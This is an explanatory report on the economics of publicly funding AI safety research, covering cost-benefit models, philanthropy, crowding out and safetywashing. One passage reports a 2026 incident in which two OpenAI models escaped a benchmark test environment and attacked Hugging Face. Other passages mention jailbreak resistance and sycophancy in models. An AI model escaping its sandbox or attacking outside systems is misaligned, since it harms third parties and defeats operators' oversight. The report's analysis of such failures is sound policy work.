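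Gan's companion paper on compute uses Anthropic's accounts to show what safety research competes with. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending went to research, model development, internal use and free users, and the rest served paying customers. Anthropic also told investors that demand for compute had historically exceeded its capacity, so a chip used for safety research could otherwise have earned revenue or helped to build the next model. Gan infers that Anthropic gives up sales to keep its research going, partly to stay ahead of rivals. If so, Anthropic is not maximising this year's profit, but the compute it withholds from customers goes mainly towards capability.

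A small share of compute does not prove that companies neglect safety research. Such research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, according to Anthropic, as reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Publication counts are also hard to compare across companies. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* uses an AI model to sort companies' research by title, but one company may list every paper while another features only selected posts. Specialist opinion does suggest underinvestment. In a survey cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority, though they were not deciding who should pay for it or what to cut.

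When a company works on safety may matter as much as how much it does. In Gan's model of a single company, diverting compute from customers to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 58 percent if the company spreads the effort evenly over time. If it concentrates the effort early, with the same loss to customers, the chance falls to 51 percent, because early knowledge makes every later stage safer. Commercial incentives favor later work, since customers complain only about products that already exist.

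### Other reasons for public money

A government might have reason to pay for some of this work even if companies spent enough overall. The policy writer Sam Hammond argued in *Politico Magazine* that alignment, unlike job losses or unfair decisions by AI, has no obvious policy solution. He concluded that the government's most important role on AI may be to fund a research project large enough for the problem.

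Public money can also make testers independent of the companies they test. A company that evaluates its own model has an interest in the result. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This should make its safety claims easier to check, but a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can stop. If it pays them, they have a reason to avoid upsetting it. A public salary removes that financial pressure, though testers may still depend on the company for access.

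Some tests require classified information. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator needs to know which details are secret and which are already in textbooks. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic on such tests since 2024. Charities cannot buy this knowledge. This argument for public funding is strong for weapons and cyber attacks but much weaker for alignment, where governments have few secrets to contribute.

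A more general reason is the need to train researchers. O'Brien and colleagues describe a shortage of people with the necessary technical skills and recommend talent programmes and subsidised access to leading models. Governments already pay to train scientists in most fields, and a doctorate takes longer than many grants last. Graduates can work for a company, a university or the state, though some will choose to help make models more capable.

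### Why philanthropy fills only part of the gap

The worked example would not deter a donor who cares equally about everyone's losses, because $50 million is a low price for $1 billion of expected benefit. Similar reasoning has brought a great deal of money into the field. But even the biggest donors have far less to spend than a government. Philanthropists might give $1.85 billion in 2026, while the US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, or more than $1.85 billion every three hours. Donors also have other causes to fund, and they cannot raise taxes when a promising line of research becomes expensive. Their giving has grown quickly, however, so a government would need to check that its grants added to theirs rather than replacing them.

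The money also comes from few funders. Coefficient Giving alone supplies most of it, so laboratories could close through no fault of their own if it changed its priorities. The field suddenly lost a major funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The staff of its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Some of today's money depends on the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation's budget would shrink if OpenAI lost value, which could happen if safety research led to rules that made the company less profitable.

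Because there are so few large donors, a handful of grantmakers effectively decide which ideas researchers get to try. They may choose well, but if they misjudge an approach, its supporters have few other places to apply, and it can take years to recognise that a funded idea has failed. Public officials make mistakes too, but the case for a public funder rests on their judging proposals independently, even if they are no wiser than Coefficient Giving's staff. That independence is currently incomplete, because philanthropies have helped pay for both the National Science Foundation's safety programme and the Alignment Project.

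## How much spending would a cost-benefit test justify?

Governments often decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost by putting a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death. Several economists and philosophers have applied this method to extinction from AI, and most of their estimates of justified spending far exceed any current budget. The estimates depend heavily on how likely the catastrophe is and how much of that risk the spending can remove, and nobody knows either number well.

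### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the sum a government uses to price small reductions in the risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the idea in *Mortality Risk Valuation* with a group of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death in the group, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is not the price of any particular person's life, because someone who would pay only $100 to avoid a tiny risk might give up everything they own to avoid certain death.

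Researchers estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death either by asking them or by observing their choices. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Most studies of AI risk use $10 million, which makes their estimates of the benefit about 30 percent lower than they would be with the department's figure.

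### A simple case

Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the next ten years. At $10 million per life, removing the whole risk is worth $100,000 to each person. If spending removes only a tenth of the risk, the benefit is $10,000 a person. For 340 million Americans that comes to $3.4 trillion, or $340 billion a year over ten years. If spending removes a thousandth of the risk, the benefit is $100 a person, or $3.4 billion a year for the country. These figures exclude benefits to people outside the United States.

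The same arithmetic also works in reverse. For any budget, it gives the reduction in risk that would make the money worth spending.

| Spending per year, for ten years | Reduction in risk needed to break even | As a share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3 in 100 million | 1/340,000 |
| $1 billion | 3 in 1 million | 1/3,400 |
| $100 billion | 3 in 10,000 | 1/34 |
| $310 billion (1% of US GDP) | 9 in 10,000 | 1/11 |

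The first row is roughly the budget of the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Ten years of it cost $100 million, the value of ten statistical lives. The centre would justify that cost by reducing the chance of 340 million deaths by 3 in 100 million, which saves about ten lives on average. If future benefits are discounted at 7 percent a year, the highest rate Shulman and Thornley consider, a benefit that arrives in ten years is worth about half as much today, so the reduction would need to be about 6 in 100 million.

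Almost anyone who takes the risk seriously will find it easy to believe that a programme could meet that threshold. But nobody could detect a change of 6 in 100 million in the chance of extinction, so a useless programme would pass the test as easily as a good one if its supporters were optimistic enough.

### Jones's model

The simple case takes the effect of spending as given. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, instead models how risk falls as spending rises. A typical person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. Extinction can happen once, at the end of a period of about ten years, with a probability δ(x) that falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

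u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the satisfaction from the rest of the person's life, and β is a discount for having to wait for it. Safety spending reduces the first term and makes it more likely that the person will live to enjoy the second. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed. Jones rearranges this condition into an equation for *s*, the share of income that should go to safety:

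s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The remaining risk is δ. The value of remaining life, *v*, is expressed as a multiple of annual consumption. The average American consumes $56,000 a year, so a value of $10 million makes *v* about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, both of which Jones considers low, the right-hand side is 0.018, which justifies spending about 1.8 percent of GDP.

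In the full model, effectiveness changes with the amount spent, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that unlimited money could remove. The rate at which the risk falls as spending rises, α, is hard to guess directly, so Jones sets it by asking what share of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem.

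| Input | Central value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger passes | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value placed on future generations | None | None in the main run |

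With the central values, Jones calculates that a country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is half as large, the justified spending falls to 8.3 percent. The lowest published result, 5.9 percent, applies if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. The highest, 29.5 percent, comes from valuing one future generation as large as the present one. If spending is more effective than in the central case, the result falls to 12.5 percent, because the country can then remove most of the removable risk for less money.

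Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent instead of 2 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs in which it was best to spend nothing fell to about 13 percent.

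A cost-benefit test justifies no spending when even the first dollar does less good than a dollar of consumption. By Jones's rough rule, this happens when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The central values give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Making the spending a fifth as effective lowers the result to 0.6, as does cutting the removable share of the risk to a fifth. An initial risk of 0.1 percent gives 0.3. A government should therefore spend nothing if the danger is very small or if money does little to reduce it.

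Jones uses Covid-19 to show that spending on this scale has a precedent. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. The comparison also suggests a lower figure than his model does, because 4 percent of one year's GDP spread over ten years is 0.4 percent a year, or about $124 billion. People also knew that staying apart would slow the virus, whereas no comparably reliable precaution exists for AI.

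### A problem with the units

Jones's larger results conflict with the simple case. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $49 trillion. To break even at $10 million per life, that spending would have to lower the risk by 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the entire 1 percent risk. In Jones's model, it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, but the spending is measured in ten-year periods, so the benefit looks about ten times too large relative to the cost. With both in ten-year periods, the value of life in the short equation falls from 180 to 18, and the justified spending falls from 1.8 percent of GDP a year to about 0.18 percent. That is still about $56 billion a year, thousands of times the budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre.

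The correction reduces the justified spending more in the full model. With the central values, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 a person and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, a benefit of $25,000. Even the first dollars, which work best, return less than half of what they cost, so the right amount to spend is zero. But if the initial risk is 5 percent, the same spending lowers it by 1.25 percentage points and is worth $125,000 a person, well above its cost. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which 5 percent was one of the median answers. Spending several percent of GDP can therefore still be justified, but only if the risk is higher or the research more effective than Jones's central values assume.

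Jones has since put more emphasis on a smaller sum. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) calls $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of GDP, easy to justify. To pass a cost-benefit test, this spending would need to reduce the risk by 3 in 10,000 over ten years, but with the model's central values it would reduce it by only about 1 in 10,000. The first projects in a neglected field could easily be three times as effective as those values imply, since researchers can start with the most promising ideas. That is a reasonable argument for spending more, but it does not come from the model.

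### Growiec and Prettner's 10 percent

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use their growth model to estimate what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up for complete safety. They conclude that even a 1 percent risk of extinction would justify giving up at least 10 percent of consumption every year. Their calculation includes that risk twice, once as soon as AI takes over the main decisions in society and again fifty years later if humanity survives. The lowest figure in their results is 12 percent. With 30 percent annual growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the share is 25 percent.

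These figures assume that the payment removes both risks with certainty. For a research budget, this assumption matters most, because no research programme can guarantee that. If the same payment removed only a tenth of each risk, the lowest figure would fall from 12 percent of consumption to about 1.3 percent.

The value the planner places on being alive also matters a great deal. Growiec and Prettner use logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. For the immediate risk, the share of consumption worth giving up is then roughly

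risk × (ln C₀ + g/ρ)

where C₀ is consumption today as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, *g* is the growth rate after the takeover and ρ is the discount rate. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. The logarithm of that number is 10.8, so a 1 percent risk is worth more than 10 percent of consumption before any growth. If people consumed only 100 times the minimum, which seems closer to the truth for much of the world, the lowest figure would be about 6 percent.

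The second term in the formula is the value of the boom that a safe AI would bring. At 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, it is 10, nearly as large as the first term. Anyone who expects AI to cause less growth would arrive at a lower figure. Growiec and Prettner regard logarithmic utility as a cautious choice, because a more risk-averse planner would give up almost everything or refuse to build the AI.

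The payments also begin only when AI takes over, and then continue forever. They come out of an economy that is growing by 5 to 40 percent a year, so 10 percent of consumption in the model is not equivalent to 10 percent of consumption today. The research would have to come earlier, when people are poorer and do not know whether a takeover will happen.

Growiec and Prettner say their result holds even for the very low risk estimate of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI doom. But in their illustration of his view, a takeover has only a 0.5 percent chance, and the two 1 percent risks apply only if a takeover happens. The overall risk is therefore about 1 in 10,000, and a planner who did not yet know whether AI would take over would pay far less than 10 percent to avoid it.

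### The case from present lives

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10 percent risk from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. Since a catastrophe might kill only five of every nine people, the average American's risk of dying in one this decade is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

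They then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years that would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's 2021 range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 percent for ten years leaves $646 billion, so the package passes the cost-benefit test. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, also exceeds the cost.

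Most of these choices are deliberately cautious. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate and the reduction of 0.5 percentage points that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. Their approach also has a political advantage. American agencies already have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, so nobody has to accept a new moral theory to apply the method to AI.

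However, pandemic measures account for almost all of the package's itemised costs, and AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion over the decade. The package could pass the cost-benefit test because of its pandemic measures even if the AI spending achieved nothing. To pass by itself under the cautious settings, the $10 billion for AI would need to lower the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000. That is less than one six-hundredth of the risk from AI this decade on Ord's estimate, so there is a good case for the AI spending on its own, but the case supports about $1 billion a year, not hundreds of billions.

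### What future generations add

Longtermists are particularly concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well. Many of them think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, and this view could justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley object to using this view as a basis for government policy. A government that acted on it might have to raise taxes sharply and cut pensions and medical care, and voters would remove that government.

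"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" proposes that cost-benefit analysis also count what citizens are willing to pay to help future generations. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things that help future people much more than present ones. The paper's main example is refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation, which would save too few living people to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

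Shulman and Thornley believe this compromise would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a full longtermist policy. The best measures would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway, and later measures add less because they overlap with earlier ones. They imagine a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

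This reasoning is less convincing for AI than for pandemics. It holds only if the measures that fail the ordinary cost-benefit test also do little to reduce risk. A long delay in building advanced AI might greatly reduce risk but also greatly harm people alive now, who would wait longer for new medicines. In that case the two policies could lead to quite different levels of risk.

### Disputed probabilities

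Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the chance of AI doom that range from less than 0.01 percent (LeCun) to more than 95 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky). A group of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 0.38 percent. The result of a cost-benefit test depends heavily on which estimate is used. At 0.01 percent, spending $100 billion a year for ten years would fail even if it removed all the risk, but at 5 percent it would pass by removing only about 1/170 of the risk.

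Nobody can check such estimates against a record of past extinctions, and surveys do not settle the matter. Jones notes that the median answer among AI researchers was 5 or 10 percent depending on the exact question, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that researchers' forecasts in an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording. Still, a government can justify a small budget without knowing the true probability. The $10 million row of the table passes the cost-benefit test at almost any estimate on the list if research removes even a small part of the risk.

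### Does the value of life extend to extinction?

Agencies designed their method for small changes in risk. In its guidance on economic analysis, the EPA (2024) says that environmental policies "marginally reduce the probability" of an early death. Studies often use a change in risk of about 1 in 10,000. At $10 million per life, that implies a payment of $1,000. Removing a 1 percent risk is a change a hundred times larger, and the implied payment of $100,000 is more than most people earn in a year. Many could not pay that much, so the multiplication probably overstates what people would pay to remove the whole risk.

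This objection is weaker against a research programme than against Jones's largest figures, because a programme that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in a million reduces each person's chance of death by an ordinary small amount.

A more difficult problem is that everyone would die together. The EPA Science Advisory Board agrees that people may value a reduction in a risk to everyone differently from a reduction in a risk to themselves, but found too little evidence to adjust the figures. Growiec and Prettner suggest that humanity should be more averse to extinction than individuals are to their own deaths, because when one person dies, other people's children carry on the species. If so, the usual value is too low for extinction, but studies of wages in dangerous jobs can't show by how much.

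### The unknown effect of research

Nobody has measured how much existential risk a dollar of research removes, so two cost-benefit analyses use openly stated guesses instead. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds and judge whether their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

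Researchers cannot test how alignment research affects the chance of extinction the way they test a drug, because they have no second civilisation without the research to compare with ours. They can measure smaller things, such as how often a model deceives its users or how long it takes to defeat a safeguard, but nobody knows how to convert an improvement on these measures into a lower chance of extinction.

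Safety research could also raise the risk, which Jones's range leaves out. As Gan observed, it can help developers build more powerful systems. Suppose a programme has a 30 percent chance of lowering the risk by 1 in a million, a 10 percent chance of raising it by 2 in a million, and otherwise has no effect. On average it lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million. That is enough to justify $10 million a year for ten years, but without the chance of harm the programme would be worth three times as much.

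In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee tries to avoid the problem by comparing budgets. Lee argues that if the United States spends 8,000 times less on alignment than on its military, its leaders must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. A commenter objected that budgets should follow what an extra dollar achieves, and that spending on AI safety might only speed up AI. Lee replied that even a 50 percent chance of the money working as well as military spending would make it half as valuable. But that 50 percent is another guess about effectiveness, and Lee also assumes that the money does no harm when it fails.

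### Willingness to pay and capacity to spend

A country might be willing to pay $300 billion a year for safety and still have no good way to spend it on research. A New York Times column reprinted in DT Next's *Future-proofing* points out that Jones does not suggest how to spend so much money. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", but that he could not give an exact figure.

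Trained researchers are scarce, so part of any sudden increase in grants would go to higher salaries for people who already do this work. Computing power is easier to buy. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on it, so a government could spend $100 billion on chips, but they would be of little use to safety without good experiments to run on them.

Jones's "mitigation" also covers more than research. It could include slowing AI development or restricting it to narrow uses such as medicine. Most of the cost of those measures would be lost economic output, as it was during Covid-19. A government that accepted his largest figures could do much of the mitigation they justify without a large research budget.

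Particular projects give a better idea of how much research money a government could use now. The Alignment Project shortlisted 41 teams that it did not fund. At its average grant of about £450,000, funding all of them would have cost roughly £18 million, or about $25 million. By the American break-even calculation, their work would justify that cost if together it lowered the risk of extinction by about 7 in a billion.

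## What are the arguments against government paying for it?

Some opponents of public funding think the risk of extinction from AI is too remote to deserve taxpayers' money, while others think it is so serious that funding research is an inadequate response. Economists worry that public grants replace private ones or merely raise salaries. Several of these objections come from people who support safety research.

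### Speculative risks and present harms

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their limited resources on harms more urgent than existential risk from AI. It accepts that a superintelligent system with badly specified goals could be extremely dangerous, but considers such systems remote. Its main evidence is a slowdown in AI progress. For example, 76 percent of 475 AI researchers surveyed by their professional association doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence. The article also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician.

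Much of this evidence is out of date. Ifeng (凤凰网) reported that by 2026 Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development. This undermines the article's conclusion that there is "still plenty of time", though it does not make extinction likely.

Other sceptics compare the case for spending to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies acting on even a tiny probability. Yoshua Bengio replies in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers, 5 percent, is not tiny. He grants that such polls alone are not enough to drive policy. Uncertainty about the size of the risk is also a reason to pay for research that might reduce that uncertainty.

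Critics on the left are more concerned about the people AI already harms. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that AI is already doing damage in fields such as war and health care. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that technology executives called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Lennard adds that the people who profit from AI would probably profit from investment in AI safety too. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for imposing the story of extinction and journalists for assuming that the people who build the technology know best.

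*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that people who saw warnings of AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current problems. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the finding leaves open whether the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Some critics also think the warnings attract investment by making AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people more worried.

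Redirecting the money would do little to reduce present harms, because there is so little of it. AISI's £66 million a year is just under £1 per person in Britain. Expertise is scarcer than money, and specialists who study loss of control have less time to check hospital software for errors. But some work serves both purposes, such as AISI's research on cyber attacks and political persuasion. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present effects on society and politics could also make other existential risks worse, though it does not estimate by how much. The Brookings article says that research on misalignment "can and should continue", so it objects to prioritising existential risk rather than to funding any work on it.

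The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made the risk look less speculative. OpenAI was testing two of its models on a benchmark, a standard test of AI performance, when they escaped from the test environment and broke into the platform. Platformer, a technology newsletter, called it the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the attack exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy.

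Others drew less dramatic conclusions. A writer for Lawfare accepted that the breach was real but accused OpenAI of using it to advertise how powerful its models were. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that a complex, tightly connected system will eventually produce.

In the usual argument for existential risk, AI systems do things their operators did not intend, get around the limits people set, and eventually become so powerful that nobody can stop them. The Hugging Face attack is direct evidence for the first two steps but almost no evidence for the last. It was also a present harm to a real company, and the kind of failure that control researchers study.

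### Crowding out

If a government pays for a project that a company or foundation would have funded anyway, taxpayers spend money without getting any additional research. Economists call this crowding out. Some of the best evidence on it comes from medicine.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2012. Governments often fund the fields in which companies already see promise, so simply comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones would mislead. At the NIH, however, funding depends partly on luck. Panels of experts in a scientific subject rank the applications, and institutes devoted to particular diseases then fund them in order of rank until the money runs out, so an application with a given rank may succeed at one institute and fail at another.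 Azoulay and colleagues compared research areas of similar quality that received different amounts for this reason.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led companies to take out 2.3 more patents. That figure includes patents that did not build on NIH research, so any private work the grants displaced would have reduced it. About half of the patents resulting from NIH funding concerned diseases other than the one the grant targeted.

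Public and private money also pay for different stages of drug development. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* cites estimates that the NIH spent $187 billion on research related to the 356 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019, or about $525 million per drug. Companies developed and launched almost all of these drugs, at an estimated cost of $1.03 billion to $1.4 billion each.

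Evidence from defence research supports the same conclusion. The economists Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used changes in military research budgets to isolate the effect of government money, and found that a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by about 5 percent.

These results only partly carry over to AI safety. Drug companies build on public research because they can patent and sell the result, but nobody can sell a theory of how to align a system that does not yet exist. Public funding for such a theory would therefore neither attract nor displace much company money. It is more likely to displace company money in areas such as the reliability of AI agents, which companies already have good commercial reasons to study.

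Public money can also displace private research by making researchers more expensive. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that because part of the money goes into higher wages, the usual estimates of its effect may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Companies without federal grants must also pay these wages, so they can afford less research. The problem could be worse in AI safety, where few people have the skills, unless governments also train researchers or recruit them from other subjects, as the Alignment Project tried to do.

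Charities pay for much of AI safety research, so their donors' reactions matter as well. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, summarises three studies:

| Charities studied | Effect of government grants on private giving |
|---|---|
| More than 8,000 in the United States | Fell by about 75 percent of the grants |
| More than 13,000 in Canada | Fell by close to 100 percent of the grants |
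| British applicants for lottery grants, 2002 to 2005 | Signs of an increase, especially for small charities |

At the American rate, a $10 million grant would leave a charity only $2.5 million better off. Most of the fall in donations occurred because charities with a grant put less effort into fundraising. In Canada, individuals who gave directly gave more, perhaps because they took a grant as a sign of quality. The British study compared charities that won a grant with charities that had similar scores but did not win one, and the winners' total income rose.

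AI safety organisations depend on a few large funders rather than on fundraising events. If the government gave a project a grant, a funder such as Coefficient Giving might move its own money to another safety project, and the field as a whole would lose nothing. Andreoni and Payne, in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, suggest requiring charities to match part of a government grant with new donations, which would give them a reason to keep fundraising. The Alignment Project nearly doubled in size as other funders joined, but some of them might have spent the money on alignment anyway.

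### Safetywashing

A government that pays for safety research may get work that mainly makes AI more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from capability. Many of them work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, so the criticism comes from inside the field.

They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score per model. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe by that measure.

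| Benchmark | What counts as safer | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
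| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. Companies will raise scores on these tests just by building bigger models, so a government that pays for higher scores gets little it would not have had anyway. The scores can also give false comfort. The researchers use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains, and they criticise Google DeepMind for using a bias test with a 76.8 percent correlation with capability as a safety metric. They also point out that researchers applying for grants have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work.

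The bottom half of the table, however, supports public funding. Bigger models are not reliably better at resisting jailbreaks, and they are more sycophantic and know more about biological weapons. These problems will not disappear as companies improve their products. A public funder could require applicants to report how closely their measure of success correlates with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend for all new safety evaluations.

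The study covered only models from 2024 or earlier and left out areas without established benchmarks, including interpretability and the detection of hidden triggers. It therefore cannot show how much of AISI's or AI Forge's research is safetywashing. Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research, because intuitive arguments were so poor at predicting which benchmarks would track capability.

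### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that even effective safety work could do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse.

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

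1. An AI system will eventually fail badly. Cappelen and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

It follows that people should not add safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is implausible. They think it is surprisingly hard to refute.

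An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on its first two premises. Suppose a weak AI system without safety measures would kill 10,000 people, while a stronger system with them would kill 10 million if it failed later. The safety measures would reduce expected deaths only if they had more than a 99.9 percent chance of preventing the later failure altogether. If the later failure would kill only 20,000, a chance above 50 percent would be enough.

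Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimistic reply that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, because safety measures rely on fallible people and devices, and because preventing all harm takes far more precision than causing some. Nor can optimists count on people to limit the damage when AI fails, because those people would be fallible too and could not reverse deaths.

The third premise is easier to dispute when the "safety measure" is research. It fits a filter that lets a company keep selling a risky model, but not a test that leads the company not to release the model. An early, small failure is also better only if people learn from it, because otherwise developers may carry on to the larger failure anyway. Finding out why the agents attacked Hugging Face, as Ryan Greenblatt helped to do, is itself safety research.

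Cappelen and colleagues also warn that if AI seems safe, it will attract more investment, and dangerous systems will arrive sooner. A government could add to this impression by citing its safety institute as proof that the technology is under control. Privately funded research can create the same false confidence, though, so the argument is not a reason to prefer it.

### The state as a buyer

Governments struggle to compete for AI researchers. The US government's main pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. CAISSI's entire budget would pay only 33 researchers at $300,000 a year, the salary AI Impacts assumed for company staff in 2016. AISI's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, now runs Resolution. Still, AISI has built up a large technical staff, so pay does not deter everyone.

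Public grants are also slow. The Alignment Project announced its winners seven months after it opened. AISI estimates that open-weight models can catch up with the cyber abilities of the best closed models in about the same time. The delay matters less for mathematical work on alignment than for tests of a particular model.

Government budgets can also be erratic. The United States doubled the NIH's budget in the five years to 2003 and then held it roughly flat in nominal terms. Scientists who train during such a boom may finish just as grants become harder to win. A sudden increase in AI safety funding could cause the same problem in a much smaller field.

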